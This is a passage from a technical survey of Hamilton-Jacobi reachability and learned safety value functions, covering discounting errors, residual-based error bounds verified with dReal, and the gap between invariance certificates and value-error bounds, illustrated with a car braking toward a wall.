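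$$V_\gamma(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\{\, g(x),\; \max_u V_\gamma(f(x,u)) \,\}.$$

Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to the same solution from any starting point. Replacing the maximum with the action of a fixed policy gives the discounted policy value that Yang and colleagues train on.

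Suppose that the margin is 1 now and $-0.5$ at every later step, whatever the control does. The undiscounted value is $-0.5$, since the constraint will certainly fail. The successor also has a discounted value of $-0.5$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the present state has the value

$$0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot \min\{1, -0.5\} = 0.25,$$

so it counts as safe one step before the violation. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. On that reading, there is an even chance that the episode ends before the violation, and 0.25 is the average of the two outcomes.

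Discounting never lowers this function. If we insert $V^*$ into the right-hand side, we get $(1-\gamma)g + \gamma V^*$, which is at least $V^*$ because $g \ge V^*$. A larger input never produces a smaller output, so repeating the step gives an increasing sequence that converges to $V_\gamma$. Hence $V_\gamma \ge V^*$, and the claimed region contains all of $K^*$ and often some unsafe states. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves the corresponding inequality for a slightly different discounted function. Yang and colleagues cite its 2024 journal version when they say that the discounted safe region is too large.

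As $\gamma$ approaches one, the discounted value at a given state approaches the undiscounted value. How close $\gamma$ has to be to give the correct sign depends on how far away the violation is. If the margin stays at 1 until it drops to $-0.5$ after $k$ steps, the discounted value is $1 - 1.5\gamma^k$. This is positive when the violation is at least 4 steps away for $\gamma = 0.9$, 41 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$, and 406 steps for $\gamma = 0.999$. No factor below one makes the value negative for every $k$, and a factor close to one also weakens the guarantee of fast convergence.

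The car shows the same effect in continuous time. So and colleagues use a discount rate $\lambda$, which corresponds to $\gamma = e^{-\lambda\Delta}$ for steps of length $\Delta$. In the sign convention used here, integrating their definition by parts gives

$$V_\lambda(x) = g(x) + \inf_{t \ge 0} \int_0^t e^{-\lambda s}\, \frac{d}{ds}\, g(x(s))\, ds.$$

The formula adds up the future changes in the margin and gives later ones less weight. For a car under full braking, it replaces the stopping distance $v^2/2$ with

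$$\frac{v}{\lambda} - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda v}}{\lambda^2}.$$

At speed 2, this is 1.14 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.87 for $\lambda = 0.1$, against a true distance of 2. At speed 20, even $\lambda = 0.1$ gives only about 114 instead of 200. For this reason, So and colleagues reduce $\lambda$ to zero during training. They also note that the exact solution for a positive $\lambda$ no longer satisfies the barrier condition.

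Discounting a policy value combines two errors with opposite signs. For half-strength braking at speed 2, the true policy value requires a gap of 4. Discounting reduces this to 3.52 for $\lambda = 0.1$, so a car at a gap of 3.6 would count as safe. The car could stop under full braking, but it would hit the wall under the half-strength policy whose value the network is supposed to represent. With $\lambda = 1$, the required gap falls to 1.51, and the states counted as safe include some from which no control can prevent a crash.

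A stricter threshold can correct for discounting. Akametalu and colleagues subtract an upper bound $L$ from the margin, discount the result, take the minimum over time and add $L$ back. They show that every unsafe state then has a value of at most $L(1 - e^{-\lambda\bar\tau})$, where $\bar\tau$ bounds the time at which the margin reaches its minimum under optimal play. A state is safe if its value exceeds this threshold. They tested the method on the car's dynamics with limits on position and speed, using $\bar\tau = 2$. The threshold is 18% of $L$ for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 33% for $\lambda = 0.2$, and the lower rate gave the tighter approximation. The correction requires knowing $\bar\tau$, which poses much the same difficulty as choosing a long enough finite horizon.

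*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discounting of Fisac and colleagues as ad hoc. Some alternatives do preserve the exact region. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply the margin itself by $e^{-\lambda t}$ before taking the minimum over time. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change the margin's sign, and the two-step example gets the value $-0.25$ and counts as unsafe.

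Over an infinite horizon, however, this function contains little information about safe states. If the margin is bounded, its discounted value tends to zero, so every state in $K^*$ has a value of exactly zero. A car 1 metre from the wall gets the same value as one 100 metres away, and any negative error in a learned approximation makes either look unsafe. Akametalu and colleagues had rejected this form because discounting a positive margin brings it closer to zero, so the minimum becomes more likely to select it. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed another function that has a convergent iteration and recovers the exact set. They mainly study how to reach a target without violating constraints, but they also adapt the method to the largest safe set.

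The direction of the error also depends on the task. For problems with a target, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a discounted value whose region is too small rather than too large. The value becomes exact in the limit under mild conditions. Intuitively, an episode that may end early can miss an accident, which makes the region too large, but it can also end before the system reaches its target, which makes the region too small.

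### What each learner approximates

The comparison below evaluates the functions for a car at speed 2, with a policy that brakes at half strength, a one-second horizon, and a discount rate of 1.

| Function | Gap needed to count as safe | Value at gap 1.6 | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value $V^*$ | 2 | −0.4 | Grid solver run until the values stop changing |
| Policy value $V^\pi$ | 4 | −2.4 | Learning from a policy's trajectories, with the discount removed by the end |
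| Finite-horizon optimal value | 1.5 | 0.1 | Network trained on the time-dependent equation |
| Discounted optimal value | 1.14 | 0.46 | Q-learning with the discounted recursion |

Q-learning estimates the value of taking each action and then the best action at every later step. Fisac and colleagues used it with their recursion to approximate the discounted optimal value, and compared the results with analytic and numerical solutions. They also used value learning and policy gradients on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Other methods train a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates how well the policy does. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that critics are usually trained by temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a particular policy. Such a critic approximates the discounted optimal value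 only if the policy becomes optimal for safety.

In Rao and colleagues' method, the policy instead maximises a task reward subject to safety. Their safety critic tracks the discounted value of this policy as it changes, and learns on a faster timescale than the function that determines the policy. They identify the states with nonnegative values as the policy's safe set only in the limit as the discount factor approaches one.

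Yang and colleagues verify a network that starts as an approximation of a discounted policy value, but after retraining on counterexamples it need not be close to any of the four functions. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) do prove a value-error bound in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, but their true value is a discounted cost accumulated over a finite horizon, not the smallest margin.

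## Bounding the distance to the true value function

A value-error bound limits the distance between a network and the true value function, which nobody has computed. The residual depends only on the network and the known equation, so a verifier can first prove that it stays below some number at every state of a domain. A theorem then converts that number into a bound on the distance to the true value function.

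### Converting a residual into an error

Let $V(x,t)$ be the finite-horizon optimal value. The conversion is simplest for the form of the equation that Solanki and colleagues use in CARe,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{0,\, H(x,\nabla V)\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = g(x),$$

where $H(x,q) = \max_u \min_d\, q \cdot f(x,u,d)$ is the Hamiltonian. Suppose that a smooth network $W$ satisfies both conditions approximately, at every state and time:

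$$|W(x,T) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \Big|\frac{\partial W}{\partial t} + \min\{0,\, H(x,\nabla W)\}\Big| \le \varepsilon_2.$$

Then

$$|W(x,t) - V(x,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 (T-t).$$

The terminal error $\varepsilon_1$ has units of value, while the equation error $\varepsilon_2$ has units of value per unit time, so $\varepsilon_2$ can accumulate over the remaining time.

The proof starts by subtracting the claimed error from the network $W$, which gives $W^- = W - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2(T-t)$. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the state, so the gradient and the Hamiltonian stay the same, while the time derivative rises by $\varepsilon_2$. This makes the left side of the equation zero or positive everywhere. At the final time, $W^-(x,T) \le g(x)$. Adding the same amount to $W$ instead gives a function $W^+$ with the opposite inequalities. The comparison principle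 for such equations then gives the bound $W^- \le V \le W^+$.

For a smooth network, the comparison principle has a short proof. Suppose that $W^-$ exceeds $V$ somewhere, and consider the state and time at which it exceeds $V$ the most. This time is earlier than $T$, since $W^- \le g$ at time $T$. Lowering $W^-$ by the maximum difference gives a smooth function that touches $V$ from below at that point. By the viscosity condition, the left side of the equation is then zero or negative there. But if we use a number slightly above $\varepsilon_2$ in the shift, the left side is strictly positive everywhere, which is a contradiction. Letting this number shrink to $\varepsilon_2$ proves the result for $W^-$, and the proof for $W^+$ is the same with the signs reversed.

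The proof uses the network's gradient at every state, so the network must be differentiable everywhere, though the value function may have creases. Networks with sine activations meet this requirement. The proof also assumes that the difference between the network and the value function has a maximum at some state. On an unbounded state space, this requires a further technical argument, which works if values and velocities are bounded.

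No smaller bound holds in general. If the system never moves ($f = 0$), then $V = g$ at all times, and the function $g + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$ has a residual of $-\varepsilon_2$ and an error of $\varepsilon_2(T-t)$. The same proof works for the form of the equation with $g - V$ as its second entry if the larger of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ replaces $\varepsilon_1$.

### Following the greedy control

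For safety, the important half of the bound is $V \ge W - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2(T-t)$, because it limits how much the network can overstate the true value. This half also follows from tracking $W$ along a single trajectory.

Start at state $x$ and time $t$, and apply the greedy control. The rate of change of $W$ along the trajectory is then at least

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial t} + H(x,\nabla W) \;\ge\; \frac{\partial W}{\partial t} + \min\{0, H(x,\nabla W)\} \;\ge\; -\varepsilon_2,$$

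whatever the disturbance does. By time $s$, the network's value has fallen by at most $\varepsilon_2(s-t)$.

The margin at time $s$ also has to be compared with the network's value there. The term $\min\{0,H\}$ is never positive, so the residual condition implies $\partial W/\partial t \ge -\varepsilon_2$ at every fixed state $y$. Between $s$ and $T$, the network's value at $y$ therefore falls by at most $\varepsilon_2(T-s)$, and at $T$ it is at most $g(y) + \varepsilon_1$. Combining the two estimates gives

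$$g(x(s)) \;\ge\; W(x(s),s) - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2(T-s) \;\ge\; W(x,t) - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2(T-t).$$

The right side is the same for every $s$ because the time from $t$ to $s$ and the time from $s$ to $T$ add up to $T-t$. The greedy control therefore keeps the smallest margin at or above this level, so the optimal value is also at or above it.

Greedy control can switch abruptly, and then the differential equation may have no ordinary solution. The bound still holds because $V$ is a supremum over all controls, including those that update the action only at short intervals. Updating this way weakens the estimate by an amount that tends to zero as the intervals shrink.

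The argument uses only two one-sided inequalities, that the residual is at least $-\varepsilon_2$ and that the end value is at most $g + \varepsilon_1$. A large positive residual or an end value far below the margin therefore doesn't weaken the bound. For example, let $W$ be $p - v^2$ for an approaching car and $p$ otherwise, at all times. Full braking makes $W$ rise at rate $v$, so $\min\{0,H\} = 0$ and the residual is zero. At the end time, $W$ is below $g = p$ by $v^2$, which is 16 at speed 4, so the two-sided theorem gives an error bound of 16 for speeds up to 4. Both one-sided inequalities hold with $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2 = 0$, so the one-sided argument gives $W \le V$ directly.

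The function $p - v^2/4$, which halves the true stopping distance, falls at a rate of $v/2$ under full braking. For speeds up to 4, this gives $\varepsilon_2 = 2$, so over a horizon of 4 the function can overstate the value by at most 8. The actual error at speed 4 is 4, which is the integral of $v/2$ over time along the braking trajectory. The bound is twice as large because it applies the maximum rate of 2 throughout, while the actual rate drops from 2 to 0 as the car slows.

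Jang and Xiao (2026) prove a more general inequality in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. If a function $W$ never exceeds the margin but overstates the value $V$ by $b$ at some state, then the negative residuals along the greedy trajectory from that state add up to at least $b$ in magnitude. They also prove that if $W$ never exceeds the margin and $\partial W/\partial t + H \ge 0$ throughout the claimed region, then $W \le V$ there.

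*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the shift argument only for the one-sided bound. Its network returns the margin $g$ minus a positive quantity times the remaining time, so for any weights the output equals $g$ at the final time and lies below it at all earlier times. If $\partial W/\partial t + H \ge -\delta$ everywhere, the network overstates the value by at most $\delta(T-t)$. Training aims for $\partial W/\partial t + H \ge \varepsilon$ with a positive $\varepsilon$, so that the expression stays nonnegative despite small training errors. This makes the method somewhat conservative, because the exact solution of the stricter problem can lie up to $\varepsilon(T-t)$ below the true value.

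The same reserve can cover errors in the model of the dynamics. Givens and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Without a reserve, the difference adds to $\varepsilon_2$. Suppose a network has learned the car's exact values for full braking, but the real brakes reach only 0.9 of full strength. The Hamiltonian changes by $0.1\,|\partial W/\partial v|$, which is at most 0.4 for speeds up to 4. Over a horizon of 4, the network therefore overstates the value by at most 1.6. The actual error at speed 4 is 0.8, because the weaker brakes let the car travel 8.8 instead of 8 in that time.

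The other half of the theorem, $V \le W + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$, says that no control can do much better than the network predicts. Watching one control isn't enough to prove this. When there is no disturbance, take any control and the path it produces, and imagine a second copy of the system that follows the same path but pauses whenever $H$ is positive at its current position. Along the copy's motion, $W$ rises at a rate of at most $\partial W/\partial t + \min\{0,H\} \le \varepsilon_2$. At time $T$ the copy therefore stands at a state $y$ with

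$$g(y) \le W(x,t) + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t).$$

The original system passed through $y$ at or before $T$, so its smallest margin is no larger than this. The proof requires a residual of at most $\varepsilon_2$ and an end value of at least $g - \varepsilon_1$, but the greedy argument requires neither.

### Why a low training loss gives no bound

Both proofs require the residual condition to hold at every state, including those in regions of almost no volume. The following example shows why bounding the average residual isn't enough.

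A vehicle is driving towards a wall with a gap in it and will arrive at time $T$. Its sideways offset from the centre of the gap is $y$, and the driver can change the offset at a speed of up to 1. The gap is too narrow by 0.5 on each side, so the margin on arrival is $-0.5 - |y|$. Only this arrival margin counts. The best the driver can do is steer towards the centre, which gives

$$V(y,t) = -0.5 - \max\{0,\, |y| - (T-t)\}.$$

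The true value function $V$ is always negative. The function $W = -0.5 - |y| + (T-t)$ satisfies this problem's equation, $\partial V/\partial t + |\partial V/\partial y| = 0$, exactly at every offset except zero, where it has no gradient. It also matches $V$ exactly at the final time. But on the centre line, two time units before arrival, $W = 1.5$ and $V = -0.5$, so $W$ classifies the vehicle as safe although no steering can get it through.

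A smooth network can closely approximate this function by rounding off the peak within a strip of width 0.001. The residual is zero outside the strip and between $-1$ and 0 inside it. Over offsets from $-2$ to 2, its average size is 0.000125, which would look like an excellent training result. But a verifier would return $\varepsilon_2 = 1$. The resulting bound of about 2 matches the actual error, because the greedy control keeps the vehicle on the centre line, where the residual is always $-1$.

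Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, such false solutions are never below the true value. This holds for any Lipschitz function with exact end values and zero residual at almost every state. A trained network has nonzero residuals of both signs and can be above or below the true value, as Jang and Xiao illustrate with DeepReach. A squared loss misses an overstatement because it averages over states. Jang and Xiao argue instead that positive and negative residuals cancel, but squared residuals can't cancel. A one-sided penalty averaged over states would be just as small in the example with the gap.

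Some theorems use average residuals to bound the error. For control problems with random noise in the dynamics, *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) bounds the mean-square error in terms of mean-square residuals, provided that the discount rate is large enough. Such a bound only weakly limits the error at any particular state, since a mean-square error of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of 1 on one ten-thousandth of the domain.

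Samples can support a proof if there is a known limit on how fast the residual changes between them. If the residual changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its size anywhere in a cell is at most its size at the centre plus $L$ times the distance from the centre to the cell's farthest point. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2026) applies this bound to a candidate function with 25 parameters and one state variable. The proof handles the dependence on the state analytically and divides time into 20,000 cells, with a proved Lipschitz constant of 0.4395. All calculations round outwards, so numerical error can't invalidate the result. The test problem has a known exact solution, and the same procedure proves that the candidate lies within $9 \times 10^{-6}$ of it. The largest error on a dense grid of samples was $1.7 \times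 10^{-6}$. The number of cells grows with dimension as quickly as the number of nodes in a grid solver.

### CARe's queries and results

CARe hands the search over all states to dReal, the solver for formulas over the real numbers. The program writes out the network as a formula, differentiates it symbolically and asks whether there is a state or time at which either condition fails:

- a state $x$ in the domain with $|W(x,T) - g(x)| > \varepsilon_1$;
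- a state $x$ in the domain and a time $t$ with $\big|\partial W/\partial t + \min\{0,H(x,\nabla W)\}\big| > \varepsilon_2$.

The queries split each absolute value into separate cases and run in parallel. All of them stop as soon as one finds a counterexample. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind exactly, so dReal works with a small tolerance. A counterexample it reports may therefore be spurious, but if it reports that none exists, the exact formula has none.

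The theorem depends on the largest residual, so Solanki and colleagues add the largest residual in each batch to the average loss. This term has a weight of 10% while training extends the time window backwards and 30% during the final refinement. If the solver finds a counterexample, training resumes with a tenth of the samples drawn near it.

Solanki and colleagues' example uses the car's dynamics, with position and velocity as the state. The task is to find the states the system can reach within one time unit from a disc around the origin. The network has a single hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, preceded by a layer that supplies polynomial terms such as $t^2$ and $x^2$. They allotted 5% of the total error $\varepsilon$ to the end condition and 95% to the equation, and reduced the error target by 10% after each success.

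| Attempt | Target $\varepsilon$ | Solver time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1,367 | Proved |
| 2 | 0.27 | 22 | Counterexample |
| 3, after retraining | 0.27 | 2,735 | Proved |
| 4 | 0.243 | 5,537 | Proved |
| 5 | 0.2187 | 237 | Counterexample |

Retraining after the fifth attempt could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 is the best certified value. The successful proofs took much longer than the failed attempts because a proof has to cover the whole domain, while a counterexample ends the search early. Taking more than an hour and a half for 16 neurons and two state variables is a serious limitation, and the authors acknowledge that dReal restricts the size of the network.

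The scale of $g$ determines whether an error of 0.243 is small. The text defines $g = p^2 + v^2 - 0.5$, which has a minimum of $-0.5$ at the centre of the disc, so the error is about half the magnitude of the minimum. But the plot's caption gives the disc a radius of 0.25, which would make the minimum $-0.0625$ and the error almost four times its magnitude.

Solanki and colleagues presented CARe at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in 2025. The preprint from March of that year proves the error bound by a different route, and one step of the proof is wrong. It defines an upper comparison function as the best achievable smallest value of $g(x(\tau)) + \varepsilon_2(\tau - t)$ over times $\tau$ from $t$ to $T$. The preprint's first theorem states that this function solves the equation

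$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{\varepsilon_2,\, H + \varepsilon_2\} = 0.$$

A system that never moves is a counterexample. Its margin is constant, so the smallest value occurs at $\tau = t$ and the comparison function equals $g$. Inserting $g$ into the equation leaves $\varepsilon_2$ on the left side instead of zero. The error is near the end of the appendix, in an inequality that bounds the sum of the comparison function a moment later and the added $\varepsilon_2$ term above by $g$. For the motionless system, this sum is larger than $g$.

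The preprint then concludes that every network with a small enough residual lies below the comparison function. This is also false, since $g + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$ passes both queries and lies above $g$. The final bound is still correct on the whole state space. The solution of the modified equation is $V + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$, with the full remaining time in place of $\tau - t$. With this solution, the proof becomes the shift argument above.

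### Discounted values

On a finite horizon, a bound on the residual gives a bound on the distance to the true value function, because residuals can accumulate only for a limited time. An undiscounted equation with no end time gives no such bound, since any constant function below the margin has zero residual, however far it is from the true value. Discounting restores the bound by reducing the weight of later errors.

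Solanki and colleagues' 2026 paper on values learned by reinforcement learning uses a cost that is zero outside a target region and negative inside it. The control minimises the discounted sum of this cost, so a negative value means the system can reach the target. If the target is the forbidden region, the input is adversarial. The paper gives two ways to bound the error.

One of them uses the Bellman operator $B$, which takes a candidate function and returns the best cost over one time step plus $\gamma$ times the candidate's value at the next state. The true value $V_\lambda$ satisfies $B V_\lambda = V_\lambda$. Applying $B$ to two functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. If $|BW - W| \le \varsigma$ everywhere, then

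$$\max|W - V_\lambda| \;\le\; \max|W - BW| + \max|BW - BV_\lambda| \;\le\; \varsigma + \gamma \max|W - V_\lambda|,$$

and rearranging gives an error of at most $\varsigma/(1-\gamma)$. With their discount rate $\lambda = 1$ and time step of 0.05, $\gamma$ is about 0.951, and the residual is multiplied by about 20.5.

The other method works in continuous time, where the equation is

$$\lambda W = \min_u \{\, h(x) + \nabla W \cdot f(x,u) \,\}$$

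for a running cost $h$. Adding a constant $c$ to $W$ leaves the gradient unchanged and raises the left side by $\lambda c$. A residual of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{pde}}$ can therefore be offset by a constant shift of $\varepsilon_{\text{pde}}/\lambda$, and comparison gives an error of at most that size.

The two methods are equally strong when $\lambda = 1$, although one multiplies the Bellman residual by about 20.5 and the other leaves the equation residual unchanged. The Bellman residual is smaller because it covers only a short step. An equation residual of 0.1 accumulates to at most $0.1(1-\gamma)/\lambda$, or about 0.0049, over one step, and multiplying this by 20.5 gives 0.1 again.

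The contraction argument also works for the discounted safety recursion of Fisac and colleagues. Bringing $\gamma$ closer to one makes the discounted value a better approximation of the undiscounted one, but it also increases the factor that multiplies the residual in the error bound. This factor is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$. For $\gamma = 0.999$, an error bound of 0.1 therefore requires a verified residual of 0.0001. This bounds only the distance to the discounted value, so a bound on the distance to $V^*$ must also include the difference between the discounted value and $V^*$.

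The experiment again uses the car's dynamics, with accelerations between $-1$ and 1. Solanki and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 sine units and exported it as an exact formula. They then used dReal to prove that the equation residual is at most 0.1 for positions and velocities between $-2.5$ and 2.5. The paper writes this bound with the symbol for the value error, which is harmless only because $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same residual bound would give a value error bound of 1.

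The authors also solved the equation numerically on the same box as a check. The network differed from this solution by roughly 0.01, mainly near the curve where the best control switches and near the edge of the box. The certified error bound of 0.1 is about ten times as large. The running cost lies between $-0.5$ and 0, so with $\lambda = 1$ every true value lies in the same range, and the bound is a fifth of that range. Because the true value is never positive, a bound of this kind can prove that the system can reach the target but cannot prove that the target is unreachable.

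### From a box to the true function

dReal checked both networks on bounded domains, while the true value function depends on everything that can happen to the system, including outside the domain. A residual bound on a box doesn't determine the error, as a system with one state variable shows.

Let $\dot x = u$ with $u$ between $-1$ and 1, and let the verified domain be the interval from 0 to 2. The target lies to the left of 0, so the running cost is zero throughout the interval. The equation becomes

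$$\lambda W = \min_u W' u = -|W'|.$$

For every constant $C \ge 0$, the function $W = -C e^{-\lambda x}$ solves this exactly, because both sides equal $-\lambda C e^{-\lambda x}$. The correct $C$ depends on the costs in the target, which the verifier never examines. Suppose these costs make the true value $-1$ at $x = 0$. Then $C = 1$, and for $\lambda = 1$ the true value at $x = 1$ is about $-0.37$. The zero function also has zero residual, but a value of zero means that the target can't be reached. The residual is also zero for $C = 100$, where the error at $x = 1$ is about 36, so no multiple of the residual can bound these errors.

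The proof of the comparison principle fails at the interval's edge, $x = 0$. The zero function exceeds the true value by $e^{-x}$, which is largest there. If we lower the zero function until it touches the true value at $x = 0$, it lies below the true value only on the interval's side of that point. The viscosity condition applies only if it lies below on both sides, so the proof cannot use the condition at the edge.

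This affects the theorem that Solanki and colleagues use for the equation residual. The theorem covers a compact region and requires a small residual and a small mismatch at the start, when the true value is zero. If the target lies outside the region, the zero function passes both solver queries with no error, even where the system can reach the target. In the experiment the target lies partly inside the box, so the zero function would fail there, but the values near the edge still depend on what happens outside. For the version without an end time, the paper mentions a boundary mismatch but reports no bound on it in the experiment. The verified residual of 0.1 therefore doesn't establish a value error of 0.1 on the whole box.

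One remedy is to bound the error on the edge of the box separately. If it is at most $E$ there, a state from which the system needs at least time $\tau$ to reach the edge has an error of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{pde}}}{\lambda}\,(1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}) + E\, e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

In the experiment, the true values lie between $-0.5$ and 0. If the verifier showed that the network's values on the edge also lie in this range, $E$ would be at most 0.5. From rest at the centre, the car needs at least 2.24 time units to reach the edge, so the error bound there would be about 0.14. Near the edge, the bound would approach 0.5, the full range of the true values.

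Another remedy is to use a domain that the system can't leave. The Bellman version of the certificate explicitly assumes that every admissible control keeps every state in the domain after one step. No box satisfies this assumption for a car that can move, because a car moving outwards at the edge of the position range immediately leaves the box.

Over a finite horizon, verifying a box larger than the region of interest is enough. The bound then holds at every state from which no trajectory can reach the edge of the box in the remaining time. CARe leaves no such margin and states its bound on the same domain where the solver checked the residual. Its plot covers positions and velocities from $-1$ to 1, and the horizon is 1. If accelerations stay between $-1$ and 1, the only states certain to remain in that square for the whole horizon have velocity zero and a position between $-0.5$ and 0.5.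 To cover the full square, the verifier would have to check positions from $-2.5$ to 2.5 and velocities from $-2$ to 2, an area five times as large. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* uses nested domains of this kind, with an outer interval from $-8$ to 8 and an inner one from $-1$ to 1.

The region can also have a shape that fits the dynamics. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) studies controllers that bring a system to rest at the lowest cost. It converts a verified residual into upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost within compact sublevel sets, which are regions where a function stays below a threshold. If the controller keeps lowering that function, the system's state can't leave the region.

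The one-sided bound requires only the greedy trajectory to stay in the verified domain under every disturbance, so trajectories under other controls may leave it. A verifier can prove this by applying the boundary test or the successor condition for invariance certificates to the domain itself. For the car, the position range then needs no upper limit, because a larger gap changes neither the residual of $p - v^2$ nor the braking motion. Full braking slows an approaching car until it stops, so a residual check for speeds from 0 to 4 covers the whole trajectory.

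## Why neither guarantee implies the other

The exact value function $V^*$ meets both guarantees because its error is zero and, as Wang and colleagues note, the optimal control keeps the region claimed by $V^*$ invariant. A learned function $W$ can meet either guarantee and fail the other, and the car provides an example of each case.

### A valid certificate with a large error

For an approaching car, the certificate $p - v^2$ lies $v^2/2$ below $V^*$. The error is 2 at speed 2 and 50 at speed 10, and it is unbounded if the speed is unbounded.

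Neither certificate condition prevents this, because neither involves $V^*$. Clement and colleagues combine the two conditions in a violation set, the set of states where at least one fails. This set is defined using only $W$, the margin and the motion under one fixed policy.

The error has two separate causes, conservatism and scale. The function $p - v^2$ is conservative because it leaves out the safe states with gaps between $v^2/2$ and $v^2$. The function $100V^*$ certifies all of $K^*$ but has the wrong scale, so at gap 10 and speed 2 it returns 800 instead of 8. A certificate can therefore cover all of $K^*$ and still have an arbitrarily large error.

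A certificate also implies nothing about states outside the claimed region, because both conditions apply only where $W \ge 0$. A state with $W = -1$ may be far from danger, or a crash may already be unavoidable.

### A small error with an unsafe region

Now let $W = V^* + \varepsilon$, which has an error of exactly $\varepsilon$ at every state. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a car at gap 1.6 and speed 2, $V^* = -0.4$ and $W = 0.1$. The car therefore counts as safe under $W$, but it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.9 even with full braking.

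This claimed region is invariant because it consists of the states with $V^* \ge -0.5$, and the optimal control never lets $V^*$ fall. However, some of these states violate the constraint. A stationary car 0.3 beyond the wall has $g = -0.3$ but $W = 0.2$, so it counts as safe. The region would be the largest safe set if the wall were 0.5 further back. More generally, if the error is at most $\varepsilon$, then $W \ge 0$ implies only $V^* \ge -\varepsilon$, so the best control can limit the violation to $\varepsilon$ but may be unable to avoid it.

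A stricter threshold corrects this. If $W(x) \ge \varepsilon$, then $V^*(x) \ge W(x) - \varepsilon \ge 0$, so the state is in $K^*$. If a state is in $K^*$, then $W(x) \ge V^*(x) - \varepsilon \ge -\varepsilon$. Together,

$$\{W \ge \varepsilon\} \;\subseteq\; K^* \;\subseteq\; \{W \ge -\varepsilon\}.$$

The bound leaves states with $W$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ undecided. The true value there can be anywhere between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, so the corrected region may leave out safe states with values up to $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a car moving at speed 2 may need a gap of 2.2 to be in the corrected region, although a gap of 2 is enough to stop.

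Moving the wall forward by $\varepsilon$ before training subtracts $\varepsilon$ from $g$ and therefore from $V^*$, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold by $\varepsilon$.

The correction works only if the error bound is measured against $V^*$ or a function that never exceeds it, such as a policy value. The car at gap 1.6 and speed 2 will hit the wall, but its one-second value is 0.1, so it passes the corrected threshold of any network within 0.05 of the one-second value function.

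### Why the corrected region need not be invariant

Every state in $\{W \ge \varepsilon\}$ is safe, but the system may be unable to stay in this region. To see this, add a ripple to the car's value function:

$$W = V^* + \varepsilon \sin(kp).$$

The error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every $k$. With $k = \pi/4$, the ripple peaks at a gap of 2. At that gap and a speed of 2, $V^* = 0$ and $W = \varepsilon$, so the state is on the edge of the corrected region.

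Under full braking, $V^*$ stays at zero while the gap shrinks, so the sine falls below 1 and $W$ falls below $\varepsilon$. Weaker braking makes $V^*$ negative, so $W$ falls even faster. Every control therefore takes the car out of the region immediately. The car is still safe, because full braking stops it just at the wall. But once it leaves the region, $W$ is in the undecided range, so the error bound no longer proves that the car is safe.

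In general, $W$ changes at a rate of $-\varepsilon k v\cos(kp)$ under full braking. Increasing $k$ can make this rate arbitrarily large while the error stays at $\varepsilon$. So a small error doesn't imply a small residual, even though a small residual implies a small error under the conditions in the previous section. The ripple in $W$ depends only on $p$, so it doesn't change the greedy control, but a ripple in $v$ could also make the greedy control wrong.

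A value-error bound does prove that an invariant set exists. The set $\{V^* \ge 2\varepsilon\}$ is invariant under the optimal control, contains every state with $W \ge 3\varepsilon$, and lies inside the corrected region $\{W \ge \varepsilon\}$. From any state with $W \ge 3\varepsilon$, some control can therefore keep the system in the corrected region forever. However, the argument uses the optimal control for $V^*$, which nobody has computed, and the bound doesn't provide a substitute.

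### From value error to distance

An error in value matters because it moves the edge of the claimed region. If $V^*$ has slope $s$ at the edge of $K^*$, an error of $\varepsilon$ moves the edge by about $\varepsilon/s$. The edge of the corrected region can lie where $V^* = 2\varepsilon$, so that region can fall short of $K^*$ by up to about $2\varepsilon/s$.

For the car, $V^*$ rises by 1 per unit of gap. An error of 0.1 therefore moves the edge by at most 0.1 in the gap direction at every speed. The slope in the speed direction is $v$, so at gap 2 the same error changes the highest safe speed by about 0.05.

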